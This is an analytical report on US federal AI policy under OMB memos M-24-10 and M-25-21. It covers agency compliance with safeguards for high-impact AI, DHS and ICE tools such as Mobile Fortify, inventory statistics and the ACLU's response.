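Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) emphasises how much the memos kept, including Chief AI Officers, governance boards, inventories and most of the risk management. It concludes that OMB chose "not to dismantle that architecture but instead to reinforce it". This is a fair description of the administrative structure. But the article doesn't mention notice or opt-out, and it presents public disclosure of waivers as new when M-24-10 already required it.

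Friedler and Selbst also find "a surprising degree of continuity", but they give more weight to the cuts. They see a move away from individual rights towards risk regulation, in which agencies manage the dangers of a system as a whole. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Friedler contributed to M-24-10, so she has some stake in both findings, since continuity makes her work look durable and the cuts removed parts of it. However, their comparison largely matches the texts.

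They also suggest why OMB cut some protections and not others. It couldn't remove civil rights entirely, because the AI in Government Act and Trump's 2020 order both mention them. Biden's 2023 order had told OMB to include notice where appropriate, but Trump had revoked that order. Some of the same people were also involved, including Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official who promoted the new memos and had worked on AI policy in Trump's first administration and in Biden's.

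Parker said the memos "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. In the White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia of OMB's technology office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI and said the new policies would increase public trust. OMB also promises in M-25-21 to protect civil rights and privacy.

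It is fair to call some of what OMB cut bureaucratic, such as the overlapping clauses on monitoring. That description is less convincing for the adverse-decision notice, which M-25-21 drops without giving a reason. An agency that already sends refusal letters could often have complied by adding a few lines to them. It would need to know which refusals were based on AI, but it has to work that out anyway to decide whether the AI is high-impact.

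## Have agencies applied the safeguards, and what has the ACLU said since?

Some agencies had the safeguards in place by the April 2026 deadline, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Justice, which run most federal law enforcement, missed it. The ACLU had promised to monitor how agencies applied the guidance. Journalists, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Brookings have done much of the detailed checking since then.

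### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked the answers against the agencies' inventories, which were less favorable than some of the answers.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
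|---|---|
| Labor | Said it complied. It lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Said it complied. It filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
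| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact. Its one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Said it hadn't had to stop any use, but its inventory doesn't sort uses by risk |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Gave no answer and posted no updated inventory |

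Veterans Affairs is the most encouraging case because it has nearly half of the government's high-impact AI uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also took four uses out of deployment, either retiring them or moving them back to pre-deployment, so the deadline had some effect.

Relabelling a system isn't necessarily evasion. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot AI assistant at a national laboratory, and an office assistant is unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

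DHS had some excuse for missing the deadline, since a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown didn't justify missing it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since M-24-10 came out in March 2024.

Agencies have made little use of waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department doesn't class that tool as high-impact, so it didn't need the waiver. The low number is weak evidence that agencies are following the seven practices, because an agency can avoid all of them without a waiver by relabelling a use as not high-impact or calling it a pilot.

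### Homeland Security and Justice after the deadline

DHS posted its update in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had by then filled in most of the safeguard fields for them. Anex-Ries asked what had happened with those tools between April and July, when M-25-21 required agencies to stop using any that didn't comply. DHS didn't respond to questions before publication.

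Some of the changes left the public with less information. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had published. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence-plate tracking tool back to a pilot, though it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". ICE did not justify the return to pilot status, which could exempt the tool from the minimum practices.

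The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, which Bowman welcomed. But DHS marked an appeal process for the tool as "not applicable". Bowman thought the tool could lead to someone being stopped from travelling or even detained.

ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely immigrants awaiting their cases outside detention were to abscond. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that ICE dropped the score because it hadn't helped in the way the agency intended, so M-25-21 may not be the reason.

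FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the Justice Department still had no updated inventory in August 2026. In January the FBI had listed nine deployed high-impact uses and hadn't completed the required practices for any of them. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that other parts of the department with high-impact AI hadn't finished the practices either, although they said work was under way. The department also said it had withheld some information because of legal restrictions on sharing it.

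The FBI's Chief AI Officer, Katie Noyes, said in August that the bureau had 139 approved uses. Its January inventory listed 50, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that the next annual inventory would include the others. Noyes also said a review board handles testing for each use, so the FBI may be doing more than it has published, but outsiders can't check.

### What the inventories add up to

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, nearly 70% more than the year before. Part of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it began listing research projects, the agency told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The total also includes pilots, retired systems and those that agencies haven't deployed yet.

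Agencies labelled 445 AI uses, about 12%, as high-impact. Veterans Affairs has 215 of them, Justice 114 and DHS 55, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a database built from OMB's file. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses of any agency, 447, but labelled only two as high-impact.

AI Analytics found a completed impact assessment for 37 of the 445 high-impact uses, and an established appeal process for 16. Another 91 assessments were in progress, and the assessment field was blank for the other 317 uses. These figures make compliance look worse than it is, because OMB requires agencies to fill in the safeguard fields only for deployed systems, and its combined file may lag behind the agencies' own inventories.

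Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) provides a better measure. It covers only deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some required safeguard information. That figure includes uses with just one missing answer, and Brookings published it on 15 April, before the late agencies had updated their inventories. The record is still poor, given that most of the questions were multiple-choice.

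Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had labelled rights-impacting or safety-impacting under Biden, 175 were labelled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Another eight uses gained a high-impact label without having had either of the earlier ones. The 32 downgraded uses included nine law enforcement uses at Justice, some of which triage threats at FBI field offices or support investigations. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

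Agencies also listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. DHS relied heavily on this category, which included 46 of its active uses in January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS argued that ELITE produces only standardised addresses, which aren't a principal basis for any decision, but that is a narrow reading if officers use the addresses to decide where to go.

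Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to M-24-10 and later worked with Selbst to compare the memos, told FedScoop that it can be "really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE agents use to identify people in the field. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity documents, and the app sends the images to CBP, whose systems search government databases for matches. The app then shows the agent possible matches with biographic details. Bloomberg reported in *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) that those databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

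ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, from January 2026, lists the app as high-impact and operational since 20 May 2025. Eight months after that date, every practice ICE had to report on was "in progress": testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, an appeal process and user feedback. ICE wrote that it would identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment. It also said it had not trained, tested or evaluated the underlying models, because CBP owns them.

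The January entry came two months before the deadline, so it didn't breach it. But M-25-21 tells agencies to test and assess high-impact AI before deploying it, and agents were already using the app to help decide whom to detain. The news site 404 Media documented the app misidentifying a woman twice during an immigration raid. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that ICE has nevertheless called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

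In July, FedScoop found most of DHS's safeguard fields complete but didn't report what ICE had entered for Mobile Fortify. The January entry shows that ICE had not finished the process M-25-21 requires for people to contest a match.

The entry doesn't show whether ICE tells people about a match, because OMB asks agencies about appeals but not about notice. Someone whose face an agent scans knows about the photograph but may not know that the software returned a wrong name, or that the agent relied on it. If the match led to a decision against them, ICE would have had to tell them under M-24-10, though perhaps not until later.

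### Why compliance is uneven

Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists anticipated much of this in *Who Governs Government AI* (2026), which argues that M-25-21 leaves agencies to design too much of their own compliance. Each agency sets up its own process for reviewing high-impact AI and granting waivers, so the protection people get depends on the agency's money and staff. Langevin accepts that a hospital tool and a policing tool carry different risks, but she objects to agencies using different procedures to manage them.

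Langevin compares the compliance plans that agencies published, mostly in autumn 2025. The General Services Administration has an AI safety team that reviews potential high-impact uses. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still working out how its AI governance body would operate. Langevin also notes that 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, and that many recently hired AI specialists were easy to dismiss because they were still in their probationary period as employees.

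Compliance has been uneven, and money and staff explain only part of it. DHS and Justice were both late, though they are among the largest departments and Langevin herself cites DHS as having well-developed AI governance. The nature of their work, or a lack of pressure from OMB, may matter more.

M-25-21 probably isn't the only cause of the inconsistency. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier federal AI rules required. She also describes the new waiver standard as more permissive, but M-24-10 allowed waivers on the same two grounds.

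OMB doesn't appear to have answered her. Eric Ueland, its deputy director for management, discussed the inventory at a conference in April 2026 and welcomed the spread of commercial chatbots. He said more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given one to at least 10,000 employees. He didn't address the missing safeguard information in the remarks that FedScoop reported.

### The ACLU's later record

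Cody Venzke's comments on DHS in April 2025 remain the clearest example of the ACLU using M-25-21 to criticise an agency. He also warned in Axios that false deportations caused by AI would "undermine the entire AI enterprise". Anex-Ries went further, saying the memo's protections were "largely missing" from the agreement that gave DHS access to tax data. The Treasury Department defended the agreement as a secure process with a legal basis, while OMB and DHS didn't comment.

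In July 2025 the ACLU called Trump's AI Action Plan, a broad national strategy, "a dangerous step backward" for civil rights. It objected mainly to federal pressure on states that regulate AI. It also opposed the plan's proposals to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's AI Risk Management Framework and to require federal contractors to supply AI free of "top-down ideological bias". The statement didn't mention the OMB memos, but it was far harsher than the ACLU's response to them.

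The ACLU's records requests are also largely separate from the memos. On 7 February 2025, two months before OMB issued them, the ACLU asked more than 40 agencies what data they had given to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and whether DOGE was using AI to analyse it (ACLU, *U.S. DOGE Service Access to Sensitive Agency Records Systems Multiagency FOIA*). It later sued the Social Security Administration and Veterans Affairs for the records. One file that the ACLU (2025) published repeats the wording of the request and is titled "No records found".

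The request concerns a gap in the public record, though it wasn't a check on compliance with M-25-21. Brookings notes that the AI use case inventories leave out AI deployed through DOGE.

### Later changes to the rules

OMB does not appear to have replaced either memo as of December 2026. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which OMB issued in December 2025, adds requirements for "unbiased AI" to federal procurement. The ACLU had warned in July that such a rule could censor AI output about race, gender and climate.

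The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, then wrote its own contract language for AI. The language took effect on 19 October 2026 and includes changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

Both additions concern purchasing, and neither appears to restore the notice and opt-out requirements that OMB dropped when it replaced M-24-10. M-25-21 still requires agencies to offer notice and opt-outs only in pilots, although they can choose to offer them more widely.
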